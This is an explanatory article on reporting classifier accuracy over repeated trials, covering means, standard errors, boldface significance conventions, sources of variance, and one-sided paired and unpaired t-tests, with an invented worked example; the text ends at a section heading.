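# Reporting classifier accuracy over repeated trials: means, standard errors and one-sided t-tests

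## How an accuracy table over repeated trials is made

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Machine-learning researchers rarely write these rules by hand and instead design methods that produce them from labeled examples. A paper that proposes a new method normally has to show that the method does better than older ones, usually in a table with one row per dataset and one column per method. In a cell that reads 84.8 (0.25), 84.8 is the mean accuracy, in percent, over several repeated trials, and 0.25 is the standard error, roughly how far that mean could be off because of chance differences between trials. In one common convention, bold marks the method with the best mean in each row and every other method whose mean is not significantly lower in a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

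The usefulness of such a cell depends a good deal on what the researchers reran and what they kept fixed between runs, and papers differ on both.

### Methods, trained classifiers and trials

People use the word "classifier" loosely to mean either a method or a trained classifier. A method is a learning algorithm together with its tuning procedure, which is how the researchers pick settings such as the learning rate. A trained classifier is the fixed prediction rule produced by running the method once on some training data. Running the method again usually produces a somewhat different rule. A trained classifier's accuracy is the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set kept apart from the training data. A method's accuracy is the average accuracy of the trained classifiers it tends to produce.

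*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, by Dietterich, distinguishes four ways that chance affects measured accuracy. A particular test set may favor one of two trained classifiers that would do equally well on the whole population. A particular training set may favor one of two methods in the same way, and with unstable methods such as decision trees, adding or deleting a few examples can change the resulting classifier a lot. Many methods also use randomness in training. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights, and the final network depends on them. Finally, some test labels may be wrong at random, which sets a floor on every classifier's error rate.

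A trial is one complete run of training and testing. A seed is a number that fixes the method's random choices in a trial, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Between trials, researchers may change only the seed, or they may also draw a new training sample or a new split into training and test data.

A single run can be more misleading for some methods than for others. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (2025), a study of classifiers that learn from pairs of examples instead of ordinary labels, repeated the data sampling and training five times. On a dataset of clothing images, one version of the proposed method had a mean accuracy of 0.851 with a standard deviation (the spread from trial to trial) of 0.085. A corrected version had a mean of 0.969 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A single run of the first version could easily have come out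 at 0.77 or 0.93, and a reader with only that figure could not have known how far it was from the mean. Limited resources are the usual reason for stopping at one run, and *LT-Soups* (2025) cites them in reporting results from one seed.

Running ten trials does not help much if the researchers then keep only the luckiest one. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (2025), which concerns forecasting error rather than classification, reports a mean squared error of 0.06661 over ten seeds, against 0.06737 for the second-best model. It then uses its best single run, with an error of 0.06594, in all later evaluations. That run beats the second-best model by nearly twice the average margin. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) also needed one trained classifier for further analysis, but chose it in a better way. It took a seed whose validation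 accuracy was closest to the median of the ten, and broke a four-way tie by choosing the seed with test accuracy closest to the median, to avoid "an unusually lucky run". Its headline result was still the mean over all ten seeds, 22.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### The boldface rule in published tables

In *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*, for example, Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019) train two-class classifiers using only unlabeled examples and a smaller number of pairs marked as same-class or different-class. Their table covers ten datasets and gives the mean accuracy and standard error over 50 trials. Bold marks "outperforming methods, chosen by one-sided t-test with the significance level 5%".

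In each trial, the researchers randomly subsample 50 or 200 pairs and 500 unlabeled examples. They choose the settings by five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the training data into five parts and checking each candidate setting on each part in turn after training on the other four. Then they train with the chosen settings and measure accuracy on 500 test samples. Tuning is part of the trial, as it should be if the table is to describe the whole method. Clustering doesn't assign class names to the groups it finds, so for the clustering baselines "accuracy" means the larger of the score and 100% minus the score, which is never below 50%.

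Written out as a procedure, the boldface rule goes as follows:

1. Find the method with the best mean in the row.
2. Test every other method against it, with the alternative hypothesis that the best method's true mean accuracy is higher.
3. Set in bold the best method and every method for which the test does not reach significance.

A mean accuracy can therefore be in bold even when another method's is higher. On the dataset ijcnn1 with 200 pairs, Shimada and colleagues print 75.1 (0.7) in bold beside 76.3 (0.5). "Outperforming" is an odd description of the lower score. They also don't state in the caption whether the t-test was paired, which can matter a great deal.

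Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, use the same test and level over 20 runs. They report balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) and AUC (the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one). They do not say in the caption what the bracketed figures are. Over 20 independent runs, the standard deviation is about four and a half times the standard error, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the precision of the means by that factor.

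Ten trials are common too, though the accompanying test varies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) tabulates means and standard errors over ten trials for classifiers that may decline to answer and receive a smaller penalty than for an error. Its captions mention no test. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* applies a one-sided t-test at the 5% level to ten runs, but only its own model ran ten times. The test treats the competing model's error as a known constant, so it ignores any variation between that model's runs.

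More recent tables show how far the meaning of bold type has drifted:

- *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for methods that learn from spreadsheet-like data, keeps the rule that bold means "not significantly worse than the best". It replaces the t-test with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on the ranks of paired differences, and corrects for the number of comparisons.
- *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels* (2026) puts only the highest score in bold, over five seeds, and prints standard deviations. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* does the same. Bold here just marks the largest number in the comparison.
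- *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) turns t-tests at the 5% level into counts. Its method has 136 wins, 59 ties and no losses in 195 comparisons, where a "tie" is any difference that misses significance.

According to a checklist reproduced in *TRL-Bench* (2026), authors should state which source of variability their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. But some published results come without a standard deviation or a number of runs, and *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which compares 27,723 results from 885 papers, needed special rules for them. Where the number of runs is missing, it assumes four. Where neither of two results has a standard deviation, it applies a very lenient rule and counts any difference between them as significant.

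### An invented example

Suppose researchers compare a new method A with a baseline B on one dataset. In each of ten trials, they draw a new training sample and seed, give the same sample and seed to both methods, and score the two trained classifiers on the same test set. The accuracies below, in percent, are fictional.

| Trial | Method A | Baseline B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
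| 2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 85.0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 0.4 |

In a paper, all of this becomes one row:

| | Method A | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (standard error), 10 trials | **84.8** (0.25) | 84.3 (0.30) |

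A is in bold because it has the best mean. Whether B should also be in bold depends on which t-test is used, because the paired and unpaired tests lead to opposite conclusions for these data.

If the researchers had run each method only once, with unrelated seeds, they could easily have ranked the two methods wrongly. Of the 100 possible pairings of one A result with one B result, B scores higher in 33 and ties in 2.

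The main thing missing from the row is the pairing. Both methods had their worst result in trial 3 and their best in trial 4, so some draws were evidently harder than others for both. The paired difference, A's accuracy minus B's in the same trial, varies much less than either column. It ranges from −0.2 to 1.0, while A's results span 2.4 points and B's span 2.7. A is ahead in nine of the ten trials. Pairing A's worst result with B's best, A's second worst with B's second best, and so on would leave the published means and standard errors unchanged. But A would then lead in only five trials, trail in four and tie in one, with differences from −2.0 to 3.1. Readers could not tell from the row which of these experiments was run.

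Whether runs are paired depends on how they were set up, and a matching seed number doesn't guarantee it. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) sets the seed before building the model and loading the data, so that methods with the same seed share initial weights and data order. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), the seed determines which samples are drawn and in what order, and every method receives the same stream. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), seven methods ran together in each replication and shared a starting sample and a train/test split. Another baseline ran separately on most of the datasets, and the study uses an unpaired test for those comparisons.

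### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers provisionally assume and then test against the data. In the invented example, the natural null hypothesis is that A is, on average, no more accurate than B. A one-sided test counts evidence against the null hypothesis in only one direction, chosen in advance, which here is A being more accurate than B.

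The p-value is the probability, if the methods did not differ, of a result at least as favorable to A as the one observed. A simple test ignores the size of the differences and counts only which method won each trial. If each method were equally likely to win any given trial, A's wins would behave like heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 11 of them contain nine heads or more, so the p-value for A's nine wins is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. A t-test also uses the sizes of the differences, but its p-value has the same meaning.

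Researchers set the significance level, usually 5%, beforehand and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. In the coin test, eight wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.055, so rejection at the 5% level requires at least nine.

A test can result in two kinds of mistake. A Type I error is declaring a difference where there is none. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of this error. For the coin test the chance is only 1.1%, because wins come in whole numbers. The other mistake is missing a difference that exists, and power is the probability of avoiding it for a difference of a given size. If A would beat B in 80% of trials in the long run, the chance that A wins at least nine of ten is only 38%, so the coin test would miss A's advantage in most experiments of this length.

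With very few trials, some tests cannot reach significance. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* notes that with three seeds, the two-sided coin test never gives a p-value below 0.25, however large the differences.

A p-value of 0.011 means that, if the null hypothesis were true, a result at least this strong would occur 1.1% of the time. Many readers mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how often new methods are real improvements. Suppose researchers run 1,000 comparisons like the one above. In 900 of them the new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and in the other 100 it has an 80% chance of winning each trial. If the researchers require at least nine wins, about 38 of the real improvements pass and so do about 10 of the others. Roughly one in five declared improvements is then spurious,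 even though each has a p-value of 0.011 or less.

Another mistake is to treat a large p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the two methods different spreads. It correctly states that with a p-value above 0.05 one cannot reject the null hypothesis that A is no better than B, but then reads such a p-value as significant evidence that A's mean is less than or equal to B's. A better method can still fail the test. In the coin example, a method that truly wins four trials in five fails 62% of the time. Likewise, when a method gets bold type with a lower mean than the best, the test has not shown that the two are equal.

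### Which question the trials answer

A null hypothesis about "A and B" could concern two trained classifiers or the two methods that produced them. Dietterich illustrates the difference with two products. A company building an instrument to classify blood cells will install one trained classifier in it, and wants the most accurate one it can get. A company selling an email program with a junk-mail filter has to choose a method, because the filter will learn anew from each user's messages.

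From this distinction, together with the amount of data and the number of application domains, Dietterich builds a taxonomy of nine questions. Four of them are about estimating a single accuracy. The other five are about comparison:

| What is the researcher comparing? | Data | Approach that Dietterich describes |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained classifiers | Large sample | Score both on a separate test set and apply McNemar's test, which uses the examples that only one of them gets wrong |
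| Two trained classifiers | Small sample | No direct answer; ask instead which method usually gives the better classifier |
| Two methods, one domain | Large sample | Train both on several training sets with no examples in common, and score them on one test set |
| Two methods, one domain | Small sample | Reuse the same data through repeated splits or cross-validation |
| Two methods, new domains | Datasets from several domains | Combine results across datasets, allowing for the uncertainty in each |

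Dietterich considers the last three questions the most important for research on learning methods, and calls the final one "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". His own paper concerns comparing two methods with a small sample from one domain. The null hypothesis is that, for a randomly drawn training set of a given size, both methods have the same error rate on a randomly drawn test example. Even this question has only an approximate answer. Holding back test data makes the training sets smaller than the full sample, so we must assume that the difference between the methods changes slowly with the amount of training data.

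With enough test data, a single run of each method can show which of two trained classifiers is more accurate. Dietterich requires several runs to compare the methods themselves, so that the test can account for variation in the training data and in the methods' internal randomness. A table over repeated trials supports such a comparison only to the extent that the trials vary both. If ten trials change the seed but keep the same training set, their spread reflects only internal randomness, and the comparison holds only for that training set. In the invented example, each trial uses a new training sample, so the results are evidence about which method is better on that dataset. More trials of the same kind would make that comparison more precise but would provide no information about other datasets.

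## What the standard error measures and what it leaves out

The bracketed figure in a table cell summarizes how much accuracy varied across trials. Researchers calculate it in several ways, and the resulting figures can differ by a factor of three or more. All of them reflect only the variation present in the trials.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Method A's ten accuracies in the invented example add up to 848.0, so the mean is 84.8. The sample standard deviation measures how far individual trials typically lie from that mean. To compute it, subtract the mean from each accuracy, square the differences, add them up, divide by n − 1 and take the square root:

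s = √( Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1) )

For A, the squared differences add up to 5.42. Dividing by 9 gives 0.602, and the square root is 0.78 percentage points. The divisor is 9 because the differences are measured from the mean of these ten results, not the method's unknown true mean. The sample mean is the value that makes the sum of squared differences smallest, so the sum is slightly too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects for this.

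The standard error is s/√n, or 0.78/√10 = 0.25 points for A. It estimates how much the mean would vary if the researchers repeated the ten-trial experiment. The formula assumes independent trials.

A confidence interval extends t standard errors on either side of the mean, where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the number of trials. For ten trials and 95% confidence, t is 2.26, so A's interval is 84.8 ± 0.56, or 84.2 to 85.4. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, 95% of intervals computed this way over many repetitions of the experiment would contain the method's true mean accuracy.

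| | Method A | Baseline B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.96 | How far a single trial typically lands from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.30 | How far a ten-trial mean typically lands from the true mean |
| 95% confidence interval | 84.2 to 85.4 | 83.6 to 85.0 | Which true means are reasonably compatible with the trials |

Someone who plans to train the method once and use the result should look at the standard deviation. The standard error or confidence interval is more useful for comparing average accuracies. As the number of trials grows, the standard deviation approaches a fixed value, while the standard error keeps shrinking and halves when the number of trials quadruples.

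This is textbook material, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, lists it in a "minimal statistical toolkit". But authors can truthfully report A's result as 84.8 ± 0.78, 84.8 ± 0.25 or 84.8 ± 0.56, depending on whether they give the standard deviation, the standard error or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. The standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, times the standard error with ten trials and about 7.1 times with 50, so a reader who doesn't know the number of trials cannot convert one into the other.

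Communities differ in whether they report standard deviations or standard errors, so it is risky to guess which one an error bar shows. Gundersen (2021), in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals*, notes that many machine-learning papers give a standard deviation, and suspects that their authors often don't realize what it describes. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, from Stats for Evals, reports that when companies that develop AI models include error bars, these are nearly always standard errors. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* recommend the standard deviation of the models' performances for readers who want to know how much a future fit will vary.

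### How rough these figures are with ten trials

If the standard error is known exactly, the interval within one standard error of the mean contains the true mean about 68% of the time, and the interval within two contains it about 95% of the time. When the standard error is estimated from ten trials, these figures fall to about 66% and 92%. With five trials they are about 63% and 88%, and with three about 58% and 82%. To restore 95% coverage, the t multiplier widens the interval to 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean for ten trials, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

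The loss of coverage at ten trials is small, but the estimated standard error can still be far from the true one. For normally distributed accuracies, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard error runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, which for A is 0.17 to 0.45 points. The same factors apply to the standard deviation, so the difference between A (0.78) and B (0.96) is not good evidence that B is more variable. It takes around 50 trials to estimate a standard deviation with a standard error of about 10% of its value.

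With only three trials, the estimate of the standard deviation is very imprecise. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of an image classifier over three training seeds and correctly labels the spreads it reports as sample standard deviations. Two of the variants have nearly the same mean, 85.167 and 85.267, but standard deviations of 0.379 and 0.120. This difference doesn't show that the second variant is more stable, because with three runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times it, and the ranges for the two variants overlap heavily. The study also gives 95% intervals for the differences between variants, the narrowest of which runs from −0.622 to 0.822 points, and states that it has not established equivalent performance.

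Results on individual test questions can give a steadier estimate of the variance between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a language model that answers the same questions several times with some randomness in each answer. One way to estimate the variance of the total score is to run the whole test a few times and take the variance of the totals. Another is to measure how much the answers to each question vary and average over questions. In the paper's worked example, the first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. But the second method gives the variance of the total only if the random variation is independent across questions. This is true of the randomness in sampling answers. A training seed changes the whole model, so its effects on different questions may be correlated, and the second method can then fail.

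These calculations do little to account for rare training runs that fail and end with an accuracy far below the rest. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 60% chance that ten trials will include no failures. The standard deviation will then be too small and the mean too high. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports such failures in image generators. When only the order of the training data changed, most runs had nearly identical scores, but an occasional run scored badly.

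### Why overlapping error bars do not settle a comparison

Error bars of one standard error run from 84.55 to 85.05 for A and from 84.00 to 84.60 for B, so they overlap slightly. The 95% intervals overlap by much more. Neither overlap determines whether A's lead is significant.

Suppose two methods have equal standard errors, each from ten independent trials. The standard error of their difference is then √2, or 1.41, times that of either mean, rather than twice as large, because the two means are unlikely to be off by the full amount in opposite directions. When one-standard-error bars just touch, the means differ by two standard errors, or 1.41 standard errors of the difference, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. There can therefore be a gap between the bars even when the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When 95% intervals just touch, the means differ by 3.2 standard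 errors of the difference and the p-value is about 0.0025, so these intervals can overlap quite a lot even when the difference is significant.

This arithmetic also assumes that the two sets of trials are independent, which is not true of the paired trials of A and B.

### What the trials redraw and what they hold fixed

Researchers can check an experiment against Dietterich's list of sources of chance variation, with the choice of settings added. A source affects the standard error only if researchers draw it again for each trial. The last column of the table below assumes that the invented example used the same test set in every trial.

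| Source of variation | What must change from trial to trial | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | The examples used for scoring | Held fixed |
| Training sample | The examples used for training | Redrawn |
| Seed | Initial weights, data order and other random choices in training | Redrawn |
| Hyperparameter search | The whole search for settings such as the learning rate | Redrawn only if each trial repeats the search |

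Suppose that the effects of the different sources of variation add. Let V be the variance due to everything redrawn in each trial and F the variance due to everything the trials share. The mean of n trials then has variance F + V/n around the accuracy the researchers want to know. The standard error estimates only √(V/n), which leaves out F.

If V comes from A's standard deviation of 0.78 points and the shared choices have a standard deviation of 1 point, then with ten trials the reported standard error is 0.25 points, but the mean is typically off by 1.03. Running 100 trials cuts the reported standard error to about a third of that, 0.08, but reduces the typical error by only 3%, to 1.00.

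When trials vary only the seed, the standard error carries no information about the other three rows of the table.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used three seeds (42, 123 and 456), which also determined which planning problems were held out for testing. Each domain had only five to ten problems, and seeds 42 and 456 happened to select the same ones. Those two runs differed by 1.5 points, all of it from training, while the run with seed 123, which had other test problems, differed by 11.0 points. The paper notes that a spread over three seeds with only two distinct splits understates the true variance. If all three seeds had produced the same split, the error bar would have been tiny, but the result would have depended just as much on the choice of problems.

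### The error from a finite test set

The variation due to the choice of test examples is the easiest to calculate. If a trained classifier has true accuracy p and researchers test it on m independently drawn examples, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/m).

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 84.8%, it is 1.1 points with 1,000 examples and 0.36 points with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the same formula and uses three language tasks chosen to cover a range of test-set sizes. The smallest, RTE, tests whether one sentence follows from another. It has 277 test examples, which gives a standard error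 of 2.2 points at 84.8% accuracy. The largest, MNLI, has 9,815 examples, which gives 0.36 points at the same accuracy.

Many datasets are small. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples in total. The test set is only part of each dataset. With 200 test examples, the standard error at 84.8% accuracy would be 2.5 points, five times the difference between A and B.

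Running more seeds on the same test set doesn't eliminate the error that comes from having a limited sample of test examples. It doesn't reduce this error for a single trained classifier, because the other runs produce different classifiers. For the method's average accuracy, it helps only partly. Some test examples are borderline, so one run gets them right and another gets them wrong, and this variation averages out over seeds. But a test set may also contain unusually many examples that the method nearly always gets wrong. These lower the measured accuracy of every run, and only new test examples can average out their effect.

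When two methods are evaluated on the same test set, taking the difference between their accuracies cancels the loss they share on hard examples, but not the loss from examples that are hard for one method and easy for the other.

### How large the different sources are

The most thorough measurement of these sources side by side is from 2021. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained models on five tasks:

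- recognizing objects in the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset;
- marking out objects in photographs;
- two language tasks, judging sentiment and RTE;
- predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system.

For each source of variation, they ran the training 200 times, changing only the random draw for that source. The sources included the data sample, the initial weights, the order of the data, and random alterations of the training examples. To vary the data sample, they drew training sets from the dataset with replacement and tested on the remaining examples. For hyperparameters, they repeated each of three common search procedures 20 times, trying up to 200 settings per search. The experiments took about eight years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

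The data sample was the largest source of variance. Initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. The hyperparameter search contributed on average as much as the initial weights, although papers that average over seeds usually run the search only once. The total variance was of the same order of magnitude as the improvements between successive published records on these tasks.

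The top result needs careful interpretation because this way of drawing the data changes both the training and test examples. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the observed spread with the binomial formula's prediction for the test set alone in three classification tasks, and found them close. This suggests that the main problem was too few test examples rather than sensitivity to the training sample.

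They also tested how precise a mean is when the trials vary only some of the sources of variation. They compared these means with those from ideal trials, which redraw every source, including the hyperparameter search. Varying only the initial weights in up to 100 trials gave a mean about as precise as that from two ideal trials, in the best of the five tasks. Redrawing the data instead matched the precision of two to ten ideal trials, depending on the task. Redrawing everything except the search matched two to 100, and took no more computation than varying the weights alone. A hundred of these trials took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred ideal ones.

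Redrawing more sources of randomness in each trial increases the spread between trials, and so the reported standard error. It also brings the mean closer to the quantity of interest, because the trials have fewer chance effects in common. A table with larger standard errors may therefore be the better one.

Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the separate variances do not add up to the total, and later work found the same for the random choices within training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models for each of three conditions and measured the standard deviation of their loss, a measure of prediction error. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent, varying both would give 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. *The FID Lottery* found a similar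 overlap between three sources of randomness in training image generators. Training is so sensitive that almost any small change leads to a different trained model, and a second change adds little further variation. Fixing the initial weights and varying the data order, or the reverse, therefore doesn't isolate a separate share of the seed's effect.

### Do some seeds produce better classifiers?

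Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that for ordinary image classifiers, differences in accuracy between seeds mostly do not mean that some runs produced better classifiers than others. He trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10 for four different lengths of time, with 60,000 runs for each. At the longest, 64 passes through the training data, mean accuracy was 94.42% and the standard deviation between runs was 0.149 points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, and the highest-scoring runs exceeded 95%.

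If those seeds had produced better classifiers, the classifiers should also have done well on other images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points more accurate than average.

This happens because, after long training, a run's errors on different images are nearly independent. Jordan gives the example of two test images, which 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs classify correctly. If success on one were independent of success on the other, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. When this independence holds for all pairs of images, a run's score is like the result of tossing one biased coin per image. The variance between runs is then the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) over all images divided by m², where eᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and m is the number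 of test images. For the 64-pass runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points.

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives, apart from a tiny correction, an estimate of how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The rounded figures give √(0.149² − 0.145²) = 0.034 points, and Jordan's estimate is 0.033. For 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the estimate was 0.034.

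This doesn't hold for all training. The table gives standard deviations between runs, in percentage points, for four of Jordan's cases. Jordan further trained a smaller and a larger version of BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

| Training | Accuracy on the test set | Estimated true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 |
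| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Some seeds really do produce better models when training is short, when the model is as unstable as the larger BERT, or when the test images differ in kind from the training images. On a set of sketches of ImageNet objects, the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.257 points, more than seven times that for ordinary photographs.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also proves a formula that estimates the variance in accuracy between runs without repeated runs. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among the examples that 70% of them assign to a class, 70% belong to that class. It also assumes that the runs hardly differ in true accuracy. The variance in their accuracy on a test set of m examples is then about the error rate divided by 2m. Jordan checked the formula on the 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes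 into two groups, and its predictions were very close.

For method A, which has an error rate of 15.2% on 1,000 test examples, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The standard deviation across the ten trials was 0.78 points. So if the example is a two-class task, all the spread in A's column could have arisen without any run being truly better than another.

In Jordan's experiment, the standard error over seeds is also far smaller than the total uncertainty. With 60,000 runs, the standard error of the mean is 0.0006 points. The binomial error for one classifier at 94.42% on 10,000 images is 0.23 points. Averaging over seeds removes the part due to disagreement between runs, which is 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances leaves about 0.18 points, roughly 300 times the standard error, and more runs on the same images would not reduce it. This figure also excludes uncertainty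 from the choice of training sample, which was the same in every run.

Newer studies have found settings where the balance is quite different:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with different seeds on identical data and found the variation between runs roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error of the test. Independent errors can never produce more spread than the binomial formula allows, so these runs must have differed in true quality.
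- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured loss instead of accuracy for a small language model. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027, and the study attributes 0.00063 to the limited size of the validation set. That is about 5% of the variance.
- *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) looked at the share of inputs for which one can prove that small changes won't alter the classifier's answer. Over ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8 points and the gap between best and worst was 83. Seeds that did well on one set of test data also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on different datasets.

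Jordan's conclusion therefore seems safe for the accuracy of standard image classifiers trained to the end, but it may not hold for language models, unstable training or measures other than accuracy. A few dozen runs are enough for a rough check. If the standard deviation between seeds is clearly larger than √(p(1 − p)/m), the seeds differ in quality. If it is smaller, they may still differ, and only the results on individual test examples can show whether they do.

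### What the NeurIPS checklist asks for

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has required authors to fill in a checklist since 2021, partly inspired by an earlier checklist on reproducibility (NeurIPS, 2021). *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces how the item on error bars grew from a single question in 2021 to a paragraph of instructions by 2024. The original question was whether authors had reported error bars, "e.g., with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple ...".

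The conference's template on Overleaf, a site for writing papers, has a longer version of the guidance. Besides naming the source of variation and the type of error bar, authors should explain how they calculated the bars and state any assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. One-sigma bars are acceptable if the paper identifies them as such. If authors haven't checked for normality, they should preferably report two-sigma bars without calling them a 96% confidence interval. This is also good advice when there are few trials, because an interval of two standard errors either side of the mean has only 92% coverage with ten trials. The template also warns against symmetric bars that would extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

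The item does not require the number of trials, which a reader needs to convert a standard deviation into a standard error. It also does not specify which sources of variation to include, so a paper that changes only the seed and reports this complies in full.

Authors may also answer "No" if they give a reason, such as the template's example that error bars would take too much computing. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "No" and has no error bars or tests. The reason it gives is that it reports the average and best result over three seeds for each method. Reporting the three standard deviations as well would have taken no extra computing.

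Recht objects to the whole exercise and asks why anyone should care whether someone reporting ten runs "properly account[s] for normal approximations". He argues that nobody has shown that the rules improve papers, and that with a test of 15 questions one can simply look at the answers. He has a point about tests that small, because at 50% accuracy the binomial standard error is 13 points, and an error bar that large adds little to reading the 15 answers. His argument is weaker for a table like the one for A and B, where authors bold a result because it is half a point higher and readers can't tell by looking whether that difference would hold up in a new set of trials.

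Figures on how often papers comply are partial. In answers to a reproducibility checklist that Pineau presents, 87% of authors said they clearly defined the measure or statistics they reported, 2% said they did not, and 11% found the question not applicable. These answers are self-reported, and the question is broader than error bars. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* examined the papers themselves in one field and found that the share reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. A paper counted if more than 30% of its results had one, which is a low threshold. The count doesn't cover whether papers explained what varied between runs.

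## The one-sided t-test, unpaired and paired

A t-test divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference and compares the result with the values that chance alone usually produces. For the ten trials of A and B, the difference is 0.5 points in both the paired and unpaired tests, but the standard error is more than three times as large in the unpaired test.

### Hypotheses and formulas

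Let μA and μB be the true mean accuracies of methods A and B. In the one-sided test, the null hypothesis is μA − μB ≤ 0, meaning that A is on average no more accurate than B, and the alternative is μA − μB > 0. In a two-sided test, the null hypothesis is μA = μB, and a large difference in either direction is evidence against it.

Welch's t-test is the usual unpaired version. It treats the two columns of accuracies as separate sets of independent runs. If a is the square of A's standard error and b is the square of B's, then

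t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(a + b)

Researchers compare t with Student's t distribution, whose shape depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data went into estimating the spread. With few degrees of freedom that estimate is unreliable, so t has to be larger to count as significant. For n trials of each method, Welch's test has approximately

(n − 1)(a + b)² / (a² + b²)

degrees of freedom. This is always between n − 1 and 2(n − 1).

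An older two-sample t-test assumes that both methods have the same true standard deviation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a paper on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, recommends Welch's test because this assumption rarely holds for two algorithms. When both methods have the same number of trials, the two tests give the same t and differ only in the degrees of freedom, so the choice rarely matters in a table like this.

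The paired test starts from the difference in each trial and ignores the separate columns. If s is the standard deviation of the n paired differences, then

t = mean difference / (s / √n)

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Eve and colleagues use this test, in its two-sided form, over 50 seeds. Their reason is that both algorithms train and are scored on identical data splits under each seed, so the two sets of scores are not independent, as Welch's test would require.

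### Both tests on the example

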